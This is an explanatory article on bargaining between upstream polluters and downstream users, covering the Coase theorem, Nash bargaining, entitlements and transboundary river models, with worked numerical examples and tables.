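# When an Upstream Polluter and a Downstream User Can Agree on a Payment

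## What an upstream polluter and a downstream user bargain over

A mine or paper mill saves money by letting its waste run into a river, while a town downstream has to pay to treat the water or a fishery loses part of its catch. Economists call this a negative externality, a cost that one party's activity imposes on another without the first party paying for it. Governments usually respond by taxing or limiting the discharge, but the two parties can also settle the matter themselves if one pays the other.

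Sometimes the downstream user pays the polluter. *Environmental applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) describes how the French mineral-water company Vittel dealt with nitrate entering its spring from nearby farms. Vittel could not make the farmers stop because their run-off stayed below the legal limit, so it bought out some of the farms and signed long-term contracts with 26 farmers. These farmers kept nitrogen fertiliser to a minimum in return for an upfront sum, a yearly fee and help with labour.

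Whether a deal like this is possible depends on what each side stands to lose and on what happens if they fail to agree. A simple example with two parties and two numbers can show how.

### Clean-up at 70, damage of 100

An upstream party discharges waste into a river, and a downstream party uses the water. Cleaning the waste would cost the upstream party 70 (in, say, thousands of euros a year). If it does not clean the waste, the downstream party loses 100. Both parties know both figures, and the law initially lets the upstream party discharge. A legal right that sets the starting position is called an entitlement.

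The upstream party's payoff is 0 if it discharges freely and −70 if it cleans. The downstream party's payoff is 0 if the river is clean and −100 if it is dirty. Without an agreement, the upstream party has no reason to spend the 70, so the payoffs are 0 and −100. This pair of payoffs is the disagreement point.

If the downstream party makes a payment, or transfer, of t in return for clean water, the upstream party's payoff is t − 70 and the downstream party's is −t. The upstream party does at least as well as it would without an agreement if t is 70 or more, and the downstream party does if t is 100 or less. The bargaining range is therefore every payment from 70 to 100. The gain from agreement is the highest joint payoff minus the sum of the two disagreement payoffs, which is −70 − (−100) = 30. The range is also 30 wide because the transfer only divides this gain between the parties.

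The two payoffs can be added together because of an assumption called transferable utility, which means that money moves payoff from one party to the other one for one. If the upstream party cleans without being paid, the payoffs are −70 for it and 0 for the downstream party. Each unit the downstream party then pays lowers its own payoff by one and raises the upstream party's by one, so the payoffs move to (−69, −1), then (−68, −2), and on through (15, −85). Every pair adds up to −70, so on a graph with one party's payoff on each axis, the pairs form a straight line that falls at 45 degrees. If the upstream party keeps polluting, payments between the two give a parallel line on which every pair adds up to −100.

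The feasible set is all the pairs of payoffs that the parties could reach by agreement. Its edge is the higher line, and by convention it includes everything below that line, because people can always throw money away. The disagreement point (0, −100) lies on the lower line, so neither party is worse off than without a deal along the stretch of the edge from (0, −70) to (30, −100). If the highest joint payoff exceeds the sum of the disagreement payoffs, some transfer makes both parties better off, whatever their other circumstances. If the two are equal, no transfer can.

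### Where in the range

That comparison does not determine the price. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that the parties settle on the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, now called the Nash bargaining solution. In the example the upstream party gains t − 70 and the downstream party gains 100 − t. The product (t − 70)(100 − t) is largest at t = 85, where each gains 15. With transferable utility the solution always splits the total gain equally. If S is the highest joint payoff and a and b are the upstream and downstream disagreement payoffs, the upstream party gets a + (S − a − b)/2 and the downstream party gets b + (S − a − b)/2.

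Nash derived the product from four axioms. There must be no other agreement that both parties would prefer. Parties in identical positions must get identical gains. Changing the zero point or units of one party's payoff must not change the agreement. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen must not change it either, so a law capping payments at 90 would leave the price at 85. This last axiom is the most disputed. A rival rule from Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Under the cap, that rule would lower the price to 82 because the upstream party could no longer receive 100.

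Axioms describe a reasonable result but not how two parties would reach it by bargaining. *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018) models that process. In each round, one party is chosen at random to propose a contract, which binds only if the other accepts. After a refusal, there is a small probability that talks end; otherwise another round begins. As that probability shrinks to zero, the parties' payoffs approach a Nash solution in which each party's share of the gain equals its probability of being the proposer. With equal probabilities, the price in the river example is 85. If the downstream party were the proposer two times in three, it would keep 20 of the 30 gain and pay 80. A party that could make a single final offer would take the whole gain, so the downstream party would pay 70 if it made that offer. The size of the gain does not depend on the bargaining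 procedure, so it makes sense to consider whether a deal exists separately from its price.

### When there is nothing to agree on

If the clean-up cost rises to 120 and the damage stays at 100, an upstream party with a right to pollute wants at least 120 to clean, but the downstream party will pay at most 100, so they make no deal. They don't need one, because their joint payoff is −100 without cleaning and would be −120 with it.

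If the downstream party instead has a right to clean water, the disagreement point moves to (−120, 0). The upstream party must then clean, which leaves the pair 20 worse off than pollution would, so both can gain from a deal. The upstream party will pay up to 120 for permission to pollute, and the downstream party will accept 100 or more. The Nash price is 110.

| Clean-up cost | Entitlement | Payoffs without agreement | Highest joint payoff | Bargaining range | State of the river |
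|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Right to pollute | 0 and −100 | −70 | 70 to 100, for cleaning | Clean |
| 70 | Right to clean water | −70 and 0 | −70 | None | Clean |
| 120 | Right to pollute | 0 and −100 | −100 | None | Dirty |
| 120 | Right to clean water | −120 and 0 | −100 | 100 to 120, for permission | Dirty |

A bargain exists only where the disagreement outcome is wasteful, meaning that without an agreement the parties would lose something they could have shared. In two of the four rows nothing is lost, so the lack of a contract is not a failure. Someone who judged rivers by counting treaties would wrongly count those two rows as failures.

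Pollution is rarely all or nothing, and the same test works for partial cuts. Okada takes a steel mill whose output harms a laundry. If the mill cuts its output by a share c, it loses c² and the laundry gains c, so each further cut costs the mill more than the last. Stopping altogether would cost the mill 1 and bring the laundry 1, so a negotiator who considered only closure would find no gain to share. Cutting by half costs 0.25 and brings 0.5, which leaves the largest available gain, 0.25. If the mill may choose its output freely, the disagreement point gives it 1 and the laundry 0. The Nash solution gives the mill 1.125 and the laundry 0.125, so the laundry pays the mill 0.375 to cut its output by half.

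### Coase's claim

In the table, the state of the river depends on the clean-up cost, and the law affects only who pays. Ronald Coase put this idea at the centre of the modern debate with *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He objected to asking how to restrain the party that does the harm, arguing that harm is reciprocal because sparing the downstream party hurts the upstream one. In one of his examples, pollution kills the fish in a stream. The economic question is whether the fish are worth more or less than what the polluter could not produce without killing them.

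Coase's main worked example has a cattle-raiser whose steers trample a neighbour's crops. Adding a third steer destroys a further $3 of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he pays $3 in damages to keep that steer. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to give it up, so he forgoes that money by keeping it. The third steer therefore costs him $3 under either rule, and the herd is the same size. Coase concluded that the final result, which maximises the value of production, is "independent of the legal position" provided that the pricing system costs nothing to run.

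Coase called the assumption that bargaining costs nothing "very unrealistic", because people who want to trade have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Rights change hands only when the gain exceeds those costs. If talks over the river cost the parties more than 30, the water would stay dirty even though cleaning it is worth the money, and the court's assignment of the right would then determine whether the river is clean. Where markets are too expensive to use, Coase thought that a single firm owning both activities, regulation, or leaving the problem alone might do better, and that only a study of actual cases could show which.

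Readers remembered the first half of Coase's argument, which assumes that negotiation is costless. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, counts 14 of the article's 44 pages on this case, which Coase regarded as a fiction useful for attacking the economics of his day. His colleague George Stigler coined the name "Coase theorem" in a 1966 textbook. Coase never proved a theorem, and economists have since stated dozens of mutually inconsistent versions.

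### What the modern theorem assumes

The version that Medema defends makes two claims, which need different support. The efficiency claim is that the parties reach the highest joint payoff whoever holds the right, and the invariance claim is that they also end up with the same use of the river.

Invariance requires payoffs that are linear in money, so that an extra euro is worth the same to a party however rich it is and whatever state the river is in. Suppose pollution deprives a household of its bathing place. The household might pay at most 60 to get it back, yet refuse to give it up for less than 140, partly because people value things more once they own them and partly because they can ask for more than they can afford to pay. Suppose also that cleaning up costs the polluter 70. If the polluter has a right to pollute, the household will not pay enough to cover the clean-up, and the river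 stays dirty. If the household has a right to clean water, the polluter will offer at most 70 to avoid cleaning up, which the household will refuse, and the river stays clean. In both cases no mutually beneficial deal remains, but the state of the river depends on who holds the legal right. Coase later answered that such effects are normally too small to matter. Medema replies that a theorem cannot rest on what is normally true.

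Endowments, meaning what each party holds before the bargaining, also matter here. A downstream party with only 50 in the bank cannot pay 70 from savings. If the damage is 100 of lost income, this hardly matters in theory, since the party could borrow against the income the deal would save. If the damage is lost enjoyment, the deal saves no income to borrow against.

Efficiency depends on known payoffs, no bargaining costs and enforcement. If only the upstream party knows that cleaning costs 70, it may hold out for 95 and lose the deal. If no court will enforce the agreement, it can take the payment of 85 and keep discharging. The parties must also know who holds the right. Deryugina and colleagues found that many disputes that seem suited to bargaining end up in court because each side believes it holds the right.

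People dispute how much this proves because they disagree about what counts as a cost of bargaining. If the term covers only meetings and paperwork, the theorem is false, because parties with private information can fail to agree even when meeting is free. If it covers everything that could stop a deal, including the cost of learning what the other side knows, the theorem is true but close to a definition. Medema takes the broad reading and accepts that no real policy problem meets the conditions, so the theorem serves as a benchmark. That seems right, and the theorem is still useful because its assumptions suggest where to look for the reason when a gain of 30 goes unclaimed.

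### Why two parties are a special case

Coase's examples each involve two parties, such as a farmer and a cattle-raiser, or a doctor and the confectioner next door. If the river's damage of 100 is instead spread over four towns that lose 25 each, the joint payoff is the same, but each town now has a reason to hold out. The other three can cover the clean-up cost of 70 between them, and the town that holds out then gets clean water for nothing. If two towns hold out, the remaining two will pay at most 50, and the river stays dirty.

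Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argued that an agreement is truly voluntary only if people may first decide whether to negotiate at all, a step they said earlier writers had overlooked. Outcomes in their model ranged from fully efficient to extremely inefficient. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016) generalized the point in *Confining the Coase Theorem*. In their model, the parties decide whether to take part, and those who do propose contracts and choose which to sign. A contract binds once everyone who pays or receives money under it has signed. They set aside outcomes in which a good contract fails only because each side expects the other not to sign. Every remaining outcome is efficient when there are two parties, but with more than two and voluntary participation, every remaining outcome is inefficient in some situations.

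One of their examples has four players, who each have a sum M and can put any part of it into a common project. Each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every player, so nobody contributes alone, though all gain if everybody does. Full contribution gives each player 1.6M. If one player stays away, the other three still gain by contributing everything, and get 1.2M each. The absent player keeps its M and also gets 1.2M, so it ends up with 2.2M, while the group's total falls from 6.4M to 5.8M. A two-party bargain does not have this temptation, because a downstream party that stays away gets dirty water, as nobody else will pay the polluter on its behalf.

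Okada argues that the three contributors and the absentee have a reason to reopen the contract, because a new agreement would recover the missing 0.6M for them to share. That would leave the absentee with 2.35M and the others with 1.35M each. He proves that if talks can always resume and are unlikely to break off, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins at once. The objection is therefore much weaker where negotiators meet year after year than where a signed deal is hard to reopen.

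When there are several polluters, bargaining can fail to produce a lasting agreement even if everyone takes part. Medema reproduces an example that Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published in 1981, with two polluting firms, A and B, that have the right to pollute, and a victim, C. All three together can earn $40,000. A and B as a pair can earn $15,000, A and C $31,000, and B and C $36,000. For a division of the $40,000 to last, each pair must get at least what it could earn without the third firm. Each firm belongs to two pairs, so the three requirements together mean that twice the total must be at least $82,000, but it is only $80,000. Whatever the three agree, some pair can do better by leaving. This cannot happen with two parties, because there is no third firm to leave with.

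The problem here arises because the polluters gain by joining forces. Together they earn $4,000 more than the $3,000 and $8,000 they earn separately. Without this extra, the three requirements add up to $78,000 and a stable division exists. The victim can then bargain with each polluter separately. Deryugina and colleagues give the conditions under which bargaining between one polluter and many victims splits into two-party bargains in the same way: cost and damage must both rise in proportion to the pollution, cleaning must have no fixed cost, and the polluter must have no market power over the victims. They call these conditions unrealistic.

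Vittel came close to such a set of separate bargains by negotiating with the farmers one at a time. Some tried to organise a union but failed because others preferred to act alone. Each contract Vittel signed reduced the bargaining power of the farmers who had not yet signed.

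## Two countries with known costs, and who holds the right to the river

French law already limited how much nitrate farmers could let run off when Vittel began to bargain. Two countries that share a river often have no such common rule and no court to set one, and each tends to claim the stretch in its own territory. Van der Laan and Moes (2012), in *Transboundary Externalities and Property Rights*, worked out what such countries have to bargain over. In their model, both countries pollute and each can choose how much, so the choice is no longer just between a clean river and a dirty one.

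Each country gains from its own pollution, since a factory that doesn't treat its waste is cheaper to run. Because the river flows one way, the upstream country suffers only from its own pollution, while the downstream country suffers from both countries' pollution. The first unit of pollution is very valuable to the country that causes it, but each further unit brings a smaller gain and does more damage than the last. Both countries know all the gains and damage, and money can pass between them without loss.

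In van der Laan and Moes's example the two countries are identical except for their place on the river. A country that discharges p gains √p, and a country whose water carries pollution q loses q². With p₁ for the upstream discharge and p₂ for the downstream one, the payoffs before any transfer are:

- upstream: √p₁ − p₁²
- downstream: √p₂ − (p₁ + p₂)²

### Each country on its own, and both together

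Without an agreement the upstream country raises its discharge for as long as the next unit brings more than it costs at home. That unit brings 1/(2√p₁), the slope of the square root, and costs 2p₁, the slope of the square. The two are equal at p₁ = 0.397. The downstream country can do nothing about the 0.397 that arrives in its water, so it picks its own discharge to satisfy 1/(2√p₂) = 2(0.397 + p₂), which gives p₂ = 0.185. Game theorists call a pair of choices like this, where each is the best reply to the other, a Nash equilibrium. (It is the same John Nash, but a separate idea from his bargaining solution.)

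Although the two countries have the same industries and the same tolerance for dirty water, the upstream country ends up with 0.473 and the downstream country with 0.092, about a fifth as much. Their total is 0.565.

To find the highest joint payoff, add the two payoffs and choose both discharges at once. The downstream condition keeps its form, because nobody lives further down. The upstream condition gains a term and becomes 1/(2√p₁) = 2p₁ + 2(p₁ + p₂), so that the upstream country also counts the damage its last unit does next door. The solution is p₁ = 0.162 and p₂ = 0.297, with payoffs of 0.376 and 0.334 that add up to 0.710. (Van der Laan and Moes round their figures, so the last digit of a sum can be off by one or two.)

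Under the efficient plan, the upstream country cuts its discharge by almost 60%, and the downstream country, which now receives cleaner water, raises its own by about 60%. Total pollution still falls, from 0.582 to 0.459, and van der Laan and Moes prove that it always does in their model. With two countries, if the total did not fall, the downstream country would face water at least as dirty as before and would discharge no more than before, so the upstream country would have to discharge at least as much as before. That is impossible because the upstream country discharges less as soon as it takes any of its neighbour's damage into account.

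### Why the upstream country will not cut for free

The efficient plan raises the joint payoff by about a quarter, but the upstream country rejects it because its own payoff would fall from 0.473 to 0.376. It would reject a milder plan too, because its payoff is highest at a discharge of 0.397 and any cut from that level, however small, would lower it. The downstream country can't offer a cut in exchange, as a country on a shared lake could, because its pollution never travels upstream. An agreement therefore requires a payment.

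This depends heavily on the assumption of transferable utility. *Sharing Transboundary Rivers Fairly and Efficiently* (Moller, 2004) reports an argument by Sadoff and colleagues that redistributing economic gains across borders is extremely complex in practice and has few successful precedents. Where they are right, the two countries cannot reach a deal over pollution alone, however great the damage, and the downstream country would have to offer something else that the upstream country wants.

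### The range under each right

If the upstream country has the right to pollute as it likes, the disagreement point is (0.473, 0.092). The upstream country will accept the efficient plan only if it is paid at least 0.473 − 0.376 = 0.097. The downstream country gains 0.334 − 0.092 = 0.242 from the plan and will pay no more than that. The bargaining range therefore runs from 0.097 to 0.242, and its width, 0.145, is the total gain from agreement. The Nash bargaining solution is the midpoint, a payment of about 0.170, which leaves each country 0.0725 better off than without a deal.

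If the downstream country instead has a right to clean water and can enforce it, then without an agreement the upstream country must discharge nothing and gets 0. The downstream country receives a clean river, which puts it in the position the upstream country had before, so it discharges 0.397 and gets 0.473. The upstream country now has to buy permission to pollute. It will pay up to 0.376, its whole payoff under the efficient plan, and the downstream country needs at least 0.473 − 0.334 = 0.139 to accept that plan. The range from 0.139 to 0.376 is 0.237 wide, and the Nash payment is about 0.258.

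The first two rows of the table give these results. The other two rows show the same calculation for a downstream country that suffers ten times the damage, 10q² instead of q².

| Downstream damage | Right held by | Payoffs without agreement (upstream, downstream) | Highest joint payoff | Gain from agreement | Bargaining range | Nash payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q² | Upstream | 0.473 and 0.092 | 0.710 | 0.145 | 0.097 to 0.242, paid to upstream | 0.170 |
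| q² | Downstream | 0 and 0.473 | 0.710 | 0.237 | 0.139 to 0.376, paid to downstream | 0.258 |
| 10q² | Upstream | 0.473 and −1.544 | 0.345 | 1.416 | 0.250 to 1.667, paid to upstream | 0.958 |
| 10q² | Downstream | 0 and 0.219 | 0.345 | 0.126 | 0.096 to 0.222, paid to downstream | 0.159 |

Payoffs here are linear in money, so Coase's invariance claim holds and the countries agree on the same discharges whoever has the right. The gain from agreement does depend on who has the right, because the two disagreement points waste different amounts. In the first pair of rows, a ban is the worse starting point. It rules out the upstream country's first units of pollution, which are the most valuable, and leaves the two countries with a total payoff of 0.473, compared with 0.565 under free pollution. With tenfold damage, free pollution is far worse than a ban, which is then fairly close to the best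 outcome. The countries therefore have much less to gain from an agreement if they start from a ban.

Under the Nash solution in the original example, the upstream country ends up with 0.546 if it holds the right to the river and 0.119 if the downstream country does. The difference of 0.427 is about three times the total gain from agreement when the upstream country holds the right.

### How much harm leaves room for a deal

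In this model, any damage at all gives the two countries something to bargain about. The upstream country stops at 0.397 because its last unit of pollution brings it no net benefit, so it loses almost nothing by giving up that unit. If it cuts its discharge by 0.01, it loses about 0.00015 and the downstream country gains about 0.0115, more than 75 times as much. A payment between those two amounts leaves both countries better off.

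Any negotiating cost will exceed the gain from an agreement if pollution does little enough damage downstream. In this example, if each unit of pollution does a small damage d, the best cut is roughly d/3 and the gain is roughly d²/6, so halving the damage reduces the gain to a quarter.

At the efficient discharge of 0.162, the next unit would be worth 0.918 to the upstream country, after its own damage, and would cost its neighbour 0.918, so there are no further gains from trade. The remaining pollution still costs the downstream country 0.139, since it would have 0.473 with clean water but has 0.334 under the efficient plan before any payment. Removing that pollution would cost the upstream country 0.376.

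James Buchanan and Craig Stubblebine drew this distinction in general terms in their 1962 article *Externality*. They called an externality Pareto-relevant if someone could change the activity to make the affected party better off without making the acting party worse off. *Why markets do not fail* (Marciano, 2010) explains that the room for negotiation in their account is the gap between what a marginal change is worth to one party and to the other. Once the parties have closed the gap, the outcome is efficient even if an externality remains. The upstream discharge of 0.397 is Pareto-relevant in this sense and the discharge of 0.162 is not, although both do harm. Buchanan and Stubblebine concluded that observing an external effect is not sufficient reason to intervene.

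When a polluter is already at its capacity limit, a deal may not be possible. Suppose the upstream country has one plant, which can discharge at most 0.25. Extra discharge would still be worth 0.5 per unit to it, so it runs the plant at full capacity. The downstream country's best reply is also to discharge 0.25, and a reduction upstream would then be worth 1 per unit to it. The countries can make a deal because 1 is more than 0.5. If the plant can discharge only 0.1, the last of that discharge is worth 1.38 per unit to the upstream country and costs the downstream country 0.87. The downstream country is 0.083 worse off than it would be with clean water, but it would not gain from any payment large enough to persuade the upstream country to cut its discharge.

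So the damage must exceed the polluter's marginal profit at the limit. The waste that cost 70 to clean was such a case, because the polluter saved the same amount on every unit and discharged all it had. Van der Laan and Moes exclude these limits by assuming that the extra benefit of pollution falls smoothly towards zero, and their result that some gain always exists depends on this assumption. A factory that already discharges all its waste may do harm that nobody has a reason to pay it to reduce.

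If the downstream country holds the right, the test is reversed, and the first unit of pollution must be worth more to the upstream country than it costs its neighbour. In the model it always is, because van der Laan and Moes assume that the first unit's value has no upper bound. For a sufficiently harmful poison it might not be, and then a complete ban is already efficient. Buchanan and Stubblebine's wording takes the acting party's present position as the baseline, which suits an upstream right. With a downstream right, the ban harms the upstream country, which pays to have it relaxed.

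The distinction also matters for the problem of large groups. On her blog, Knowledge Problem, Lynne Kiesling imagines a neighbour who enjoys a keen gardener's flowers and gives the gardener $20. If the gardener has already planted everything worth planting, the $20 changes hands but no new flowers appear. Haddock (2003), in *Irrelevant Internalities, Irrelevant Externalities, and Irrelevant Anxieties*, argues from cases like this that an effect on a huge number of people may be relevant, in Buchanan and Stubblebine's sense, to only a few of them. If those few can find the other side, they can reach an agreement without the rest.

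If a fish hatchery needs far cleaner water than the towns around it, the towns may gain nothing from a further cut in pollution once the hatchery has paid for the water it needs. The bargain then needs only two parties instead of a dozen. But Haddock's argument depends on the towns reaching a point where they don't need cleaner water. If every extra unit of pollution harms every town, as van der Laan and Moes assume, every town gains from the next cut and is again tempted to hold out.

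### When both countries claim the right

International lawyers have a name for each of the two starting points. Under absolute territorial sovereignty, or the Harmon doctrine, a country may do what it likes with the river on its own territory. Under unlimited territorial integrity, a country may insist that the river reach it undiminished in quantity and unchanged in quality. In the example, the first doctrine puts the disagreement point at (0.473, 0.092) and the second puts it at (0, 0.473). Van der Laan and Moes (2012) found no binding international law that chooses between them, only the writings of legal scholars.

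If each country insists on the doctrine that suits it, each demands 0.473. The two demands add up to 0.946 and the river can yield at most 0.710, so no agreement meets both. (Van der Laan and Moes compare the demands with 0.565, their total without cooperation. They should have used 0.710, but their conclusion still holds.) The clash does not depend on the numbers chosen, because the upstream country must discharge freely to get its full claim and must discharge nothing for the downstream country to get its own.

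The claims also conflict in the payments they require. Under the efficient plan, the upstream country must receive at least 0.097 to meet its claim, and the downstream country must receive at least 0.139 to meet its own. These payments go in opposite directions, so they are 0.236 apart, which is also the amount by which the claims exceed the joint payoff. Any payment between them, including no payment, leaves both countries with less than they claim.

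A pair of claims cannot serve as a disagreement point, because a disagreement point has to be something that would actually happen if talks failed. What happens on a river is that the upstream country goes on discharging 0.397 and the water carries it down. Van der Laan and Moes give the downstream country its clean river only on the condition that it can enforce its right. Without enforcement the true fallback remains (0.473, 0.092), whatever either government says about the law, and the range remains 0.097 to 0.242. (An upstream country that can threaten to discharge more than suits it moves the fallback again.)

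The downstream country may have good reasons not to give up the argument and pay, even though that arithmetic favors doing so. If paying now would count as admitting that the upstream country holds the right, the downstream country could lose something worth 0.427 in the example to get a share of a 0.145 gain. The upstream country has the same reason not to accept clean-up duties for nothing. Both can sensibly hold out while the river stays at 0.565. Sigman found that pollution just upstream of international borders is more than 40% above average levels, which Van der Laan and Moes blame on unclear rights.

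Here the lack of an agreement is a real failure, because a gain of 0.145 goes unclaimed. With the plant that could discharge only 0.1, there was nothing to gain from an agreement. To tell the two cases apart, an observer would need to know the polluter's marginal profit and the neighbour's marginal damage.

### Splitting the difference

A third doctrine, which lawyers call the territorial integration of all basin states, treats the river as the common property of all the states along it and entitles each to a reasonable and equitable share. Van der Laan and Moes turn it into a rule by taking a weighted average of the divisions the other two doctrines would produce if the party with the right received its full claim and no more. Territorial sovereignty gives the upstream country 0.473 and its neighbour 0.237. Territorial integrity reverses these figures. With equal weights each country gets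 0.355, so the upstream country cuts its discharge and also pays its neighbour about 0.021.

The upstream country would get 0.473 without an agreement, so it will not accept 0.355 from the even split unless something other than the bargain forces it to, even though the split looks fair because the two countries differ only in where they lie. It would reject every other average for the same reason, since any weight on territorial integrity leaves it with less than 0.473. Van der Laan and Moes suggest that the weights could reflect the countries' existing power, or that the countries could bargain over them. That is reasonable, though a downstream country powerful enough to obtain a favourable weight has in effect already changed the disagreement point.

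Actual treaties seem to draw little on either of the two extreme doctrines. Moller cites Aaron Wolf's comparison of 145 freshwater treaties, in which Wolf saw negotiators move over time from arguing about rights towards arguing about needs, such as water for farming. Moller also gives a count in which only 33 of 149 agreements contain an explicit sharing rule, and nine of those give each of two countries half the flow. These figures are about water more than waste, and an equal split of the flow has no obvious counterpart for a pollutant.

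### Holding the upstream country to what it could get alone

Another line of work uses both doctrines, with territorial sovereignty as a floor and territorial integrity as a ceiling. *Sharing a river* (Ambec and Sprumont, 2002) studies countries that divide water and compensate each other with money. It requires that no group of countries get less than it could achieve with the water it controls (the floor) or more than it could achieve if the other countries were not there (the ceiling). Only one division meets both conditions. Called the downstream incremental distribution, it gives each country what it adds to the joint payoff by joining the countries upstream of it. *Sharing a river among satiable agents* (Ambec and Ehlers, 2008) finds that this is still the only such division when countries can have enough water and want no more.

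Steinmann and Winkler (2015), in *Sharing a River with Downstream Externalities*, extended the result to pollution. This was not routine, because a cut in pollution benefits every country downstream, whereas water benefits only the country that drinks it. In their model, each country starts with a fixed amount of waste and decides how much to clean up. The floor is what a group can secure for itself if nobody outside it cleans anything, and the ceiling is what it would get if nobody outside it polluted. In the basic version, waste harms only the countries below the polluter, so no country cleans up on its own initiative. Steinmann and Winkler note that the proof also works when waste harms the polluter itself, as in van der Laan and Moes's example.

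With two countries, no one lies above the upstream country, so whether others clean up makes no difference to it. Its floor and ceiling are both 0.473, so it must receive exactly that. The payment is therefore 0.097, the bottom of the range. The downstream country has a floor of 0.092 and a ceiling of 0.473, and it gets 0.237, which includes the whole gain of 0.145. In the example where the waste cost 70 to clean and did 100 of damage, the same rule would set the price at 70.

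Moller describes Ambec and Sprumont's division as a compromise between the two doctrines. For two countries and a pollutant, calling it a compromise seems generous, because van der Laan and Moes arrive at the same payment from territorial sovereignty alone. The upstream country gets everything it claims, while the downstream country pays for its cleaner water and gets half of what it claims. The ceiling adds that the upstream country may not end up better off than if it had the river to itself, so it can recover the cost of its cut but can't profit from its position. The Nash payment of 0.170 would break that rule by leaving the upstream country with 0.546.

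Ambec and Sprumont, quoted by Moller, justify the ceiling by arguing that when no party bears special responsibility for an externality, everyone should take up a share of it and nobody should end up with a higher payoff than they could hope for alone. This is easier to accept for water, where every country draws on the same limited flow, than for waste, where one country does all the harm and the other receives it. A follower of Coase would reply that the harm from waste is also reciprocal.

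One objection to this division is that the upstream country gains nothing by signing. It gets 0.473 with or without the agreement, so if its cleaning costs turn out even slightly higher than expected, it is better off leaving. With the Nash payment, it could absorb an extra cost of 0.0725 before that happened. Ordinary bargaining would also lead to a payment of 0.097 only in special cases. In Okada's model, the payment falls to the bottom of the range only as the downstream party comes to make all the proposals. The division may be a sound standard of fairness, but a downstream government that offered 0.097 and refused to raise it would be relying on its neighbour to sign without gaining anything.

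The downstream country can keep the whole gain from an agreement and still be worse off than if it had neither industry nor river, which would leave it at zero. With tenfold damage, the minimum payment is 0.250 and the downstream country keeps all of the 1.416 that the agreement creates, but it ends up at −0.127. Van der Laan and Moes prove that territorial sovereignty always gives each country at least what it would have without an agreement but can leave a downstream country below zero. Territorial integrity never leaves a country below zero, but it can give an upstream country less than it would get by refusing to sign.

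## A polluter that can threaten to discharge more

Until now the upstream country has discharged 0.397 whenever talks failed, because that level suits it best. It could instead threaten to discharge more if there is no deal. The extra discharge would harm the upstream country but harm its neighbour more, so the neighbour might pay extra to avoid it. The parties would then choose the disagreement point themselves.

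Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier bargaining theory to cover threats. In the first of two stages, each party commits to what it will do if talks fail, taking into account how this threat will affect the second stage. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, and in the second stage the parties reach the Nash bargaining solution from that point.

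As before, S is the highest joint payoff, but a and b are now the upstream and downstream payoffs if both parties carry out their threats. The upstream party's final payoff is:

a + (S − a − b)/2 = S/2 + (a − b)/2

Threats do not change S, so the upstream party wants a − b to be as large as possible and the downstream party wants it as small as possible. A threat that would cost the upstream party 1 and the downstream party 3 if carried out raises the upstream party's final payoff by 1.

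In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) give an example in which one player can walk out and leave both with nothing. If the first player stays, the second chooses payoffs of either (1, 5) or (2, 4), with the first player's payoff listed first. Without side payments, the second player chooses (1, 5), and the first stays because 1 is better than nothing. With side payments, Nash's solution gives each player 3, because walking out would leave them with equal payoffs. If the second player can make walking out cost the first player 1, the split becomes 2.5 and 3.5, because a threat is worth less when it costs more to carry out.

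This result does not depend on Nash's way of dividing a gain. According to *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), rival theories of how players choose threats, including one built on the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, all give the same answer for two players with transferable utility.

### The river example, step by step

With benefit √p and cost q², the upstream payoff minus the downstream payoff is:

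√p₁ − p₁² − √p₂ + (p₁ + p₂)²

The last square expands to p₁² + 2p₁p₂ + p₂², and its first term cancels the upstream country's own damage:

√p₁ + 2p₁p₂ + p₂² − √p₂

The upstream country's waste does the same damage p₁² on both sides of the border, so it cancels out of the difference. The rest of the difference keeps growing with p₁. Without a limit on discharge there is no best threat, because a larger threat always brings a larger payment, though in practice the downstream country would run out of money.

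The downstream country wants the difference to be small, but its waste never reaches its neighbour. It can only raise its own payoff, so it chooses its discharge as before.

Now suppose the upstream country can discharge at most 1, about two and a half times the amount that suits it best, and threatens to discharge the maximum.

- Its own payoff would be √1 − 1² = 0.
- The downstream country's best reply solves 1/(2√p₂) = 2(1 + p₂), which gives p₂ = 0.056.
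- The downstream payoff would be √0.056 − 1.056² = 0.237 − 1.115 = −0.878.
- The difference between the two payoffs is therefore 0.878, and the highest joint payoff is still 0.710.
- The upstream country ends up with (0.710 + 0.878)/2 = 0.79, and the downstream country with (0.710 − 0.878)/2 = −0.08.
- The efficient plan alone gives the upstream country 0.376, so the payment is about 0.42.

Without the threat, the payment is 0.17. The threat lowers the minimum the upstream country would accept by 0.473 and raises the maximum the downstream country would pay by 0.970, so the midpoint of the range rises by half the difference, about 0.25.

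The table repeats the calculation for other threats.

| Threatened discharge | Payoffs if carried out (upstream, downstream) | Final payoffs (upstream, downstream) | Payment to upstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.397 | 0.47 and 0.09 | 0.55 and 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 and −0.04 | 0.60 and 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0 and −0.88 | 0.79 and −0.08 | 0.42 |
| 2 | −2.59 and −3.94 | 1.03 and −0.32 | 0.65 |

### What limits the threat

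The upstream country needs spare capacity to make this threat. The plant that could discharge only 0.25 was already running at full capacity, so its owner could not threaten to discharge more. Neither could the polluter that would have to spend 70 on cleaning, because it already discharged all its waste. In both cases the ordinary Nash payment still applies.

A legal limit can have the same effect. If a treaty capped the upstream discharge at 0.397, the upstream country would not have to cut anything, yet the payment would fall from 0.42 to 0.17. This is because the cap would rule out the high discharges that the upstream country uses as threats without intending to choose them. Under Nash's earlier theory, removing options that nobody would choose made no difference.

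If the downstream country has an enforceable right to clean water, the upstream country cannot lawfully discharge anything without permission, and the disagreement point stays at (0, 0.473). The upstream country now gets 0.79 with the right to discharge and 0.12 without it, so threats raise the value of owning the right from 0.43 to 0.68.

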